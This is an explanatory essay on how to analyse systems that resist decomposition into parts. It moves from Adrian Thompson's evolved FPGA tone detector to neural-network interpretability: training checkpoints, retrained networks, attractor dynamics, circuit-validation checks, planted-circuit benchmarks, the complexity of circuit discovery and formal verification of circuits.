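An analyst who has failed to divide a system into parts can still find out what it responds to, what it tolerates and whether it is likely to fail later. The best-documented example is the tone-detecting circuit that Adrian Thompson described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to work out how it operates. They never identified the main physical effect it relies on, but they answered most of the questions an engineer would ask before using it.

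### Evolving a circuit on a real chip

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip on which software sets what each cell computes and how the cells connect. The circuit was confined to a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell could connect only to its four neighbours, and 18 bits specified its function and connections, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

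The task is trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Together, the cells therefore had to produce behaviour at least 20,000 times slower than any one of them, which many people thought was impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was roughly the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Each new generation kept the best circuit unchanged and filled the other 49 places with recombined and mutated copies of good ones, averaging 2.7 mutations per circuit. An earlier scoring method had checked only whether the output counted as high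 or low. It failed, probably because small improvements did not raise the score.

The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, the output was almost perfect for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 strange waveforms had replaced this behaviour, mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

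Engineers treat the chip's cells as logic gates that output either 0 or 1. This works only if signals have time to settle before they loop back to where they started, so designers follow rules to ensure that they do. Thompson's experiment did not enforce those rules, so the search could select any circuit that scored well, including one that depended on intermediate voltages or exact delays.

### Finding the cells that matter

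The final circuit was full of feedback loops and had no visible modules. Thompson first traced the wiring backwards from the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires could affect it through a connected path.

He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp, or hold at a constant output, without changing the circuit's behaviour. A program clamped a random cell at 0 or 1 and measured the score. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another.

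Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, yet clamping all of them clearly made the circuit worse. The same can happen in any step-by-step ablation. If a test can detect only losses above 1 per cent, a researcher could remove ten components that each contribute 0.5 per cent, one at a time, without detecting any loss, even though performance may fall by 5 per cent in total. Thompson checked the doubtful cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

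Only 32 cells remained, and a few of them had no wired path to the output. One sent its output to no other cell, but holding that output constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells were interacting through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. If he had relied on the wiring diagram alone, he would have discarded cells that the circuit needed, because a diagram of connections includes only the interactions assumed to matter.

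### How fragile was it?

In Thompson's measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees that occurred during evolution. He then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones was wrong for a small fraction of the time. The circuit has nevertheless become a popular example of a solution that works only where it evolved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, understates the circuit's tolerance when it reports that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

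Thompson also tested tones that were not used in scoring. At the usual temperature, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched rapidly from one to the other. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these thresholds. Errors occurred at extreme temperatures because one of the two scoring tones was no longer safely outside the range between the thresholds.

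The circuit's performance depended on exactly where it was loaded. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. It also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip. Such chips differ physically more than their specifications suggest. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021) loaded one simple oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz.

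Experiments like Thompson's became rare after the manufacturer discontinued his chip, because manufacturers kept the configuration formats of later chips secret. Engineers have since decoded the format of one modern chip, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone detector evolved on it. Researchers can now study this kind of system again, although the new circuit may work differently from Thompson's.

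### Precise questions instead of parts

Thompson and Layzell point out that functional decomposition may be impossible for an evolved circuit. They propose replacing the demand for "understanding" with precise questions about the circuit's behaviour, chosen for their bearing on whether anyone can use it. For the tone detector, an engineer might ask:

- Which property of the input determines the output?
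- How soon after the input changes is the output correct?
- What changes in temperature or hardware can the circuit tolerate?
- Could it work normally for a long time and then fail?

Testing alone cannot settle the last question. Even simple dynamical systems can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change without an outside cause. The search tested each circuit for five seconds, so it could easily have selected one with this fault. Longer tests would have made the search impractically slow.

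Watching the circuit perform its task also reveals little about how it works. The search selected circuits for giving the right output, so the output mostly reflects the task. Thompson and Layzell therefore examined the circuit's internal signals and its behaviour in abnormal conditions.

### No activity during the pulse

The analysis began with a diagram that showed every cell as an ordinary logic gate. This could not fully describe the circuit, but it showed that a high input broke almost every feedback loop. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is, and the loops contained many gates whose output could be fixed by one input in this way. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, most of the circuit had to settle into fixed values. The only remaining loop, which supplied the output, normally held its current value.

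Next they replaced the continuous tone with single high pulses, which the search had never used. A short pulse, half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone, set the output high, and a long one, half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone, set it low. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, as long as each gap lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. The output took its new value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

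So the circuit measured the length of a pulse while, according to the logic diagram, nothing in it was changing. Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways:

- Power use, which rises when voltages inside such a chip change, fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they managed to observe every feedback loop while it still worked, and found no activity during the pulse.
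- They built a detector out of two spare cells to catch signals too brief to show up at the pin. It caught none.

Attempts to reproduce the behaviour elsewhere failed. A computer simulation confirmed that the circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones, even when the delays and stray capacitances were varied. A version built from separate small chips did not work either. The original chip registered the length of the pulse through some physical property that neither copy included.

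The most informative evidence came from the circuit's ancestors. Thompson and Layzell traced the evolutionary run back to the first circuit whose behaviour depended on the input frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The circuit it descended from always oscillated at the lower frequency. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not matter, such as where a cell took an input it did not use. This again suggested that the timing depended on the physical chip rather than the logic, and it showed the effect before later generations had built on it.

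### What they established anyway

Thompson and Layzell used this clue to find the same two kinds of oscillation inside the final circuit. One group of cells, part A, starts to oscillate when a pulse ends, and the length of the pulse determines which oscillation begins. Two other groups, B and C, use the difference between the oscillations during the first 100 nanoseconds to produce a steady output. The researchers successfully simulated this later stage.

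The simulation also explained why the cells with no wired path to the output mattered. The delays on the connections from A to B and C are crucial, and these cells all lie on or directly beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells in the real circuit. The cells therefore matter because their presence adjusts the timing of nearby signals, not because of anything they compute.

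Thompson and Layzell did not find out how the length of the pulse determines the way part A starts. They ruled out signals circulating in the circuit, heat produced by the circuit itself, and metastability (a gate hovering between 0 and 1). Their best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell could still conclude that long-term misbehaviour is highly unlikely. A long-term fault can develop only if something builds up or persists from one cycle to the next, and very little can persist because every high half-cycle forces the circuit into a stable logic state. The argument has one gap, because the unknown effect stores information that the logic state does not show, and resetting the logic state might not erase it. The circuit's correct responses to isolated pulses make such lasting effects less likely. Ageing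 and temperature changes are separate risks that a reset cannot remove.

The circuit had some identifiable parts, since A, B and C perform recognisable stages of the work. But they interact closely just after a pulse, and no cell or group of cells is the timer. The analysis succeeded because its most important conclusion did not depend on finding a timer.

### The same tools for neural networks

Neural networks are easier to study than physical circuits in one way, because the weights and the arithmetic define a network completely. Its behaviour cannot depend on a hidden capacitance, and a copy behaves like the original apart from rounding errors. An analyst can also record every activation without disturbing the network. The difficulty is finding a useful description of all these numbers.

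Most of the tools have a counterpart.

| Tool used on the circuit | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Abnormal signals and temperatures | Inputs unlike the training data, or noise added to the activations |
| Simulation | A simplified replacement, such as a model built from transcoder features |
| Rebuilding in other components | A new network built by hand to use the suspected mechanism |
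| Power use | The total amount of activity at each moment |
| Ancestors | Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training |
| Relatives in the population | Networks trained again from different random weights |

The replacement models behind attribution graphs are a well-developed form of simulation, but they depend on dividing the network into features. Comparing the whole network with its ancestors and relatives is more useful here because it does not require finding any parts first.

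### Ancestors: looking back through training

The finished form of a mechanism can hide how it developed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how language models learn to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The study used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published 154 checkpoints of each model.

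Early in training, the models got worse at this task. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, a model with 160 million parameters ranked the correct name higher in only 32 per cent of prompts, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving over the same period, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal the problem.

Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of the model's 144 attention heads as likely causes. Replacing these heads' output with an average made the model favour the correct name more. When they changed the name at the position the heads were reading from, the heads promoted the new name, which shows that they were copying the name at that position. In the early checkpoint, a head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model had hardly begun to do so. Transplanting that head's final weights into the checkpoint recovered 35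 to 68 per cent of the eventual improvement, depending on the size of the model.

An analyst with only the finished model would have interpreted the same activations differently. In the early checkpoint, disrupting the activations at the second "John" moved the model's preference towards the correct name by 0.95 points. In the finished model, the same disruption moved it away by 4.12 points. Copying is visible in the early checkpoint because suppression does not yet mask it, much as the two oscillations were visible in the circuit's ancestor before later cells had turned them into a steady output.

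Ancestors can show where a mechanism came from, but the final system may work differently. Barez and colleagues warn that abilities can appear suddenly after a little further training, so tests of a checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. A network's internals can also change while its performance stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that some features developed from detectors of particular words into detectors of grammatical categories even after accuracy had levelled off. Analysts therefore have to test the final model to confirm anything they infer from an ancestor.

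Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat a model as a snapshot of a process rather than a fixed object. They cite earlier work in which a model's checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the model would finally memorise. This kind of research depends on developers saving and sharing checkpoints.

### Relatives: training the network again

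When Thompson moved all 50 final circuits to the new region of the chip, the former best lost 7 per cent of its score, but another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. Comparing these closely related circuits showed that the fragility was specific to one version of the design.

Neural networks that perform equally well can differ much more than this. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a small two-layer transformer to sort lists of whole numbers. The training data came in the same order each time, and only the initial weights changed. Every network they compared sorted lists of the training length perfectly.

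The networks nevertheless fell into two groups. Removing the attention in the second layer left accuracy at 100 per cent in one group and reduced it to about zero in the other. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort lists much longer than those in training.

Testing the networks on lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in a random order, distinguishes the groups without looking inside them. The networks that used only one attention layer failed on these lists, even at the length on which they had trained. Random lists of that length rarely consist of consecutive numbers, but the gaps between neighbouring values shrink as lists get longer. If the numbers run from 1 to 512, a random list of 32 has an average gap of about 16, while a list of all 512 has a gap of 1 throughout. Longer lists therefore contain more of the cases that these networks cannot handle.

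The result is also a reason not to assume that the simpler mechanism is more reliable. The simpler mechanism was worse at sorting longer lists, but when Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, those that relied on one attention layer handled longer lists better.

Larger language models vary too. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of the same design from different initial weights. They matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, using a scale on which identical attention patterns score 1. This measure is generous because it always takes the best match. In one eight-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and weight decay made heads more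 consistent. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, varied much less than the heads did.

A claim about what a particular attention head does may therefore hold for one network but not for another with the same design and training data. An auditor approving a single model needs to know only how that model works, but a researcher studying how language models in general handle pronouns needs to check several. Biderman and colleagues write that studying a phenomenon across random starting points means treating the differences between the resulting networks as noise, and that researchers should make that choice deliberately.

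Related networks can also give the auditor rival explanations to test. If other networks trained the same way sometimes learn a different algorithm, the auditor can look for inputs on which the algorithms give different outputs and try them on the model. Training many copies of a large model is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Dahiya and Blondin checked their result on nine of these runs and found the early drop in accuracy in all of them.

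### Describing a system by its states

Dynamical systems theory describes how a whole system changes over time, and it doesn't require the system to have functional parts. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with the input, determines what happens next. An attractor is a state, or a repeating sequence of states, that the system moves towards from nearby states. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

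Consider a memory made of two neurons, x and y. At each step both take the same new value:

new value = 0.8x + 0.8y + input

with anything above 1 cut to 1 and anything below −1 raised to −1. With no input, a system that starts with both neurons at 0.1 moves to 0.16, 0.26, 0.41, 0.66 and then 1, where it stays. If both start at −0.1, they end at −1. If both are exactly 0 they remain there, but any disturbance that doesn't cancel out will drive them away. The system therefore has two stable states and an unstable one between them.

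We can use this description to predict how the system responds to input. Suppose both neurons are at −1 and an input arrives for one step. The new value is −1.6 plus the input, so an input of 1 gives −0.6, and the neurons fall back to −1. An input of 2 gives 0.4, and they rise to 1. A single input below 1.6 therefore has no lasting effect, while one above 1.6 switches both neurons to 1. We can also tell, without running the system, that it will keep its value indefinitely if nothing disturbs it.

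The two stable states exist only because each neuron supports the other, so it would be misleading to call either one the memory. With y held at 0, x keeps only 80 per cent of its value at each step, and a starting value of 1 falls to 0.11 after ten steps. The same happens to y when x is held at 0.

The explanation of the tone detector has the same form. While the input is high, parts A and B have a single stable state, which they reach within 20 nanoseconds. When the input falls, part A can enter either of two oscillations. These facts are enough to support the argument about long-term failure, but they don't explain why a long pulse leads to one oscillation and a short pulse to the other.

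Attractors come in several kinds. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. Networks that had to remember the last signal on each of several channels developed one stable state for every combination of signals, so three channels required eight states. Networks that generated a wave settled into a repeating cycle, and those that tracked a position developed a continuous surface of states that served as a map.

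Huang and colleagues also found that when a task was made harder, separately trained networks had more similar dynamics but more different weights. For demanding tasks, a description of the dynamics may therefore apply to a whole family of networks even when a description of the weights applies to only one. However, the dynamics are not always consistent across networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the group of neurons behind the slowest rhythm stayed largely independent in every training run, but the relations between the faster rhythms varied between runs.

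### Memory without a stable state

Some networks store information in constantly changing patterns of activity, so an analyst who looked only for stable states would find no memory in them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find such networks by penalising each new network for resembling those trained before it. The resulting networks sometimes performed better than ordinary ones in unfamiliar conditions.

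The same can happen when a network has to save energy. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that receives a number and has to output it after a delay. If large weights are penalised, the best design holds the number steadily in a single direction of activity. If activity is penalised, the best design is nearly inactive during the delay, and a faint trace of the number passes through many directions in turn, growing just before the output is due. When they trained nonlinear networks to remember one of two signals, a strong enough penalty on activity likewise made the stable states disappear.

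These quiet networks resemble the tone detector, which also showed no activity while it registered the length of a pulse. In the networks, however, the trace is present in the activations, and a precise enough recording will capture it. It is easy to overlook because the directions with the most activity are not the ones that most affect the output.

Quiet memory also makes a network more sensitive to noise, for a reason that Qian and Pehlevan derive exactly. Let x(t) be the activity at time t when the number to remember is 1. Let q(t) list how much the final output would change for a small push to each neuron at that time. Because the network is linear, the final output is the inner product of the two, so throughout the delay

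q(t) · x(t) = 1

If the activity has a length of 0.1, the sensitivity must have a length of at least 10. Adding this up over a delay of length τ gives

(total squared activity) × (total squared sensitivity) ≥ τ²

The variance of the output noise is proportional to the total squared sensitivity, so a network already at this limit can cut its activity cost to a tenth only if that variance rises at least tenfold. The relation is not exact in nonlinear networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off there.

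The formula suggests a test that doesn't require identifying the network's parts. An analyst can slightly perturb the activations during the delay, in many different directions, and measure how much each perturbation changes the later output. The network is vulnerable in the directions with the largest effects, even if a recording of its normal activity shows almost nothing there.

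## Checking an explanation and knowing its limits

After finding a plausible mechanism, a researcher still has to show that the system uses it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for an explanation. Behavioural faithfulness requires it to give the same outputs as the system, and explanatory faithfulness requires its intermediate steps to match as well. The greenhouse network's label, which attributed the fan to a neuron that copies the day's high, matches the network's outputs on frost-free days but not its intermediate steps.

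### Four checks

Explanations of large networks rarely predict exact activations, so the analyst has to test them by experiment.

1. Predict the system's output on new inputs, and write the prediction down before running them. Include inputs on which the explanation implies that the system will make a mistake.
2. Make an internal change that should alter the output, and predict the direction and size of the effect.
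3. Make an internal change that should leave the output alone, such as disturbing components that the explanation omits.
4. Compare the explanation with a rival. If both have passed every test so far, look for an experiment on which they disagree.

The table applies these checks to two explanations of the greenhouse network. In the first, the neurons hold the sum and difference of the high and low. In the second, neuron 1 copies the high for the fan and neuron 2 copies the low for the heater. Each cell lists the fan output, then the heater output. The last two experiments start from the day with a high of 20 and a low of 10.

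| Experiment | Expected from sum and difference | Expected from separate copies | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present a high of 10 and a low of 20 | 15, 15 | 10, 20 | 15, 15 |
| Add 4 to neuron 1 | 22, 12 | 24, 10 | 22, 12 |
| Add 4 to both neurons | 24, 10 | 24, 14 | 24, 10 |

The last experiment also tests a prediction of no effect, since the heater should stay at 10 if the neurons hold a sum and a difference.

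*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that hand-made circuits and those from most of the automated methods tested often preserved most of a model's correct behaviour but did not adequately account for its errors. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one may describe how to do the task, but it does not describe how the model does it. The bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model did better, because it predicted a mistake that the complete model then made.

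The result of the third check depends on how the analyst disturbs the omitted components. The software toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that the choice between setting them to zero, to their average or to their values on another input can change the verdict, and can even reverse the ranking of two methods. It is therefore worth trying several replacements, including the most damaging one that an adversarial search can find.

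The rival explanation in the fourth check may simply be that the procedure created the "mechanism" it found. This is probably the case if the same procedure finds an equally good one in a network with random weights. Tests of self-reports need controls for the same reason.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A tool that finds no parts may be inadequate, so analysts should first try it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Another team had already photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games.

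Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Some transistors were essential to just one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have wrongly concluded that it had transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

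The transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two bits, and none is dedicated to a game. But a transistor in the adder could seem specific to Donkey Kong if the other games happened not to need the sums it affects while starting up. Together with a transistor needed only for Space Invaders, it would even form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games, so testing more of them would probably have shown that the transistors were not specific to one game. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game.

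Recordings were misleading too. The activity of five transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them has a direct role in setting it. A statistical analysis of which regions influence which others found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, influences the other registers.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor, and they simulated only the start of three games. But the chip was an easy subject in several ways. People had designed it in modules, it behaves deterministically, and the researchers could manipulate every transistor. If a method cannot find the modules in such a chip, its failure to find modules in another system is weak evidence that there are none.

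### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can do the same for neural networks by planting a circuit and checking whether a tool recovers it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 small transformers that implement known programs, plus one built around a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2. To make a network with a planted program, researchers:

1. Write a short program for processing a sequence.
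2. Compile it into a transformer, so that they know which component performs each step.
3. Train a second transformer to perform the same steps in matching components. Swapping activations between two inputs must change the output as the program implies if the swap is inside the circuit, and must not change it if the swap is outside.

The second transformer is more useful than the compiled one because its weights look more like those of an ordinary network. Every network in the collection passed both swapping tests on all the validation data. But planting a circuit does not always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extended the collection and had to discard 21 of 30 candidates because the trained transformer did not reproduce its program's behaviour on new inputs.

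*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three automated methods for finding circuits in 16 InterpBench networks. Missed connections made up 72 to 81 per cent of each method's errors, and wrongly included connections made up the rest. A circuit found by these methods is therefore more likely to be missing connections than to contain wrong ones, so it is particularly important to test the effect of disturbing components outside the circuit.

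Interpretability tools need testing, and so do the scores used to judge them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the usual faithfulness scores can rank the worse one higher. On one task, the reference circuit agreed with the model only 34 per cent of the time, less often than several automatically discovered circuits, so the reference itself may be a poor standard. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests autoencoder scores in a similar way, using artificial activations made from 16,384 known features to check whether better scores go with better recovery of those features.

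A tool that succeeds on a planted circuit may not succeed on a network that nobody designed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises this concern and notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary. Planted circuits are most useful for exposing bad tools, since a tool that misses a known circuit is unlikely to be reliable on an unknown one.

### Two circuits that both pass

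Sometimes a tool cannot recover *the* circuit because several fit equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- component 1 = input 2
- components 2 and 3 = input 1
- components 4 and 5 = input 1 XOR input 2
- component 6 = input 2 XOR input 2, which is always 0

The network outputs the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the output always equals input 2. Component 1 gives this output by itself. So do components 2 and 4 together:

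| Input 1 | Input 2 | Whole network | Component 1 alone | Components 2 and 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These two circuits share no components, yet both are right on every possible input. Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 are right on every input.

Ablating one component at a time does not solve the problem. Component 1 works alone. The circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 also works, but removing any one of the three breaks it, so all three seem necessary even though 2 and 3 can be removed together.

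A stricter test gives the components outside the circuit the values they would have on some other input, instead of removing them. The circuit containing only component 1 and the circuit containing components 2 and 4 still pass if all the outside values come from the same input, because those values cancel. If each value can come from a different input, they no longer cancel and both circuits fail. The smallest circuit that passes this version of the test consists of components 1 to 5.

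The better answer depends on what it is for. In normal use, components 2 and 3 together contribute nothing to the output, so a description of the behaviour can leave them out. An engineer who plans to edit component 2 needs to know about both, because changing only one changes the output.

The same ambiguity affects descriptions of what a circuit does. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that many different algorithms can match the same network. Location can be ambiguous too, since a single algorithm may fit several subspaces of one network perfectly. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can accept several explanations if they agree on the relevant inputs and interventions, but finding out how the network really works requires another way to choose among them.

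Gauderis and colleagues would choose the most concise explanation that is faithful enough, which in the example is component 1. They accept that conciseness depends partly on the reader. The transformers that learned to sort by two different methods show that a short explanation is not necessarily the true one.

### When any network matches any algorithm

In one formal sense, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing the network internally has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. An alignment map specifies which features of the activations are supposed to correspond to each step of the algorithm. To test this, researchers use activation patching to replace the features for one step with their values from a second input, then check whether the network's output is what the algorithm would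 give after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues' proof that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to parts of the network in a compatible order.
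- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a powerful enough map can identify both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the replacement, and insert activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

Their experiments show how this can mislead. Small networks were given two pairs of items and had to detect when the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the equality comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network performed them. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. The most powerful map also matched the algorithm to an untrained network in more than 80 per cent of tests.

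The proof shows that a perfect map exists, not that someone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map for the language task on names missing from its training data, it failed. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, and so is fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. Allowing only linear maps helps, but even these sometimes gave results better than the network's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map.

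### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A network with 60 neurons has more than a billion billion subsets of neurons. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 36 years, and adding 20 neurons would make it take a million times longer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked when a cleverer search could avoid these long running times. Their results are for ordinary layered networks, with a circuit defined as a set of neurons.

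| Question | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can some set of at most k neurons produce the same output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does some set of at most k neurons overlap every circuit that works alone? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a list of suspects? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
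| Which circuit works alone, and which of its neurons would break it if removed? | fast | unknown |

"Fast" means that the time grows only as a power of the network's size. For an NP-complete question, checking a proposed answer is fast, but no known method finds an answer fast in every case, and none can exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe. For a coNP-complete question, checking a single counterexample is fast, but ruling out every counterexample may not be. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are thought to be harder still. Checking that a circuit matches the network on one input takes one run of each, but checking that it matches on every input requires ruling out all possible disagreements.

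The problem remains hard when the network is shallow. It also remains hard when accepting a circuit close to the smallest size, under any of the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. But the question about suspects becomes manageable when the list is short, and the last question in the table is easy. If the whole network gives the right output and the network with every neuron removed does not, then removing the neurons in a fixed order must make the output go wrong at some step. Testing the halfway point identifies a half that contains such a step, and repeating this finds one in about ten tests for a thousand neurons. The neurons remaining just before that step form a working circuit, and removing the next neuron breaks it.

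The resulting circuit can contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time, succeed mainly at this easier task. This would explain why the circuits these methods find look convincing on the inputs tested but are often too large or fail on other inputs.

These worst-case results imply that every fast method must fail on some networks, but not necessarily on the one an analyst wants to understand. Gradient descent might produce networks whose circuits are unusually easy to find. Many other NP-complete problems are routinely solved in practice. One of these is the satisfiability problem, for which good software exists, and the single-input versions of several circuit questions can be translated into it. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but think the experimental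 evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Guarantees and what they cost

For small networks, software can prove that a circuit is faithful throughout a region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this by joining the network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. A verification program must then prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount for every input within a small distance of a chosen image.

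The paper compares the circuits found in this way with circuits tested only on sampled inputs. The table gives averages for four image classifiers.

| Classifier | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time with sampling | Time with proof | Size with sampling | Size with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
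| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the proved circuits held throughout the region and were only slightly larger. But the proofs took thousands of times as long, and each one covers only small changes to the chosen images. Current verification programs cannot handle the largest models.

The stricter test from the XOR example also guarantees that adding a component never breaks a working circuit. It requires the circuit to match the network even when the components outside the circuit take any mixture of values from different inputs. Under ordinary tests, adding a component can break a working circuit, as adding component 2 to component 1 does. With the stricter test, a simple search that removes one component at a time ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be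 removed, though a smaller circuit may exist.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied the related question of whether a system could do without one of its inputs. Showing that the input is needed takes only two cases that differ in that input and require different decisions. Showing that it is unnecessary means proving that no such pair exists. This is easy with a complete table of cases, but if the system is a compact circuit with yes-or-no inputs, the question is coNP-complete, even when there are only two possible decisions.

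Simas describes a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, with four possible values per block. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every decision. Over all 4,294,967,296 possible combinations, 15 were needed. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that shows it is necessary. An auditor who relied on the held-out images would have removed blocks that the classifier sometimes uses.

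The classifier is a decision tree, and each of its leaves covers a box of inputs that receive the same answer. Simas could therefore compare the boxes instead of trying four billion combinations. The question is hard in general, but the form of this system made it easy to answer.

### When to stop looking

An analyst can stop when every explanation that passed the checks leads to the same decision. Thompson and Layzell could advise on the tone detector's long-term reliability without identifying the physical effect behind its timing. An engineer deciding only whether a component is safe to remove may not need to know which of several algorithms the rest of the network uses.

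Stopping is also reasonable when a search finds nothing but reliably recovers planted structure in networks of similar size and type. If the remaining question is hard, a narrower version may be enough. For example, one can ask whether the output stays the same when any of six suspect neurons is removed, for inputs within a stated range, instead of asking for the smallest circuit that works on every input.

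### Restrict the construction or inspect the result?

The digit classifier was easy to audit because its builders had restricted its form. In 2025, AI safety researchers debated whether to build advanced AI under such restrictions or to train it freely and try to understand it afterwards.

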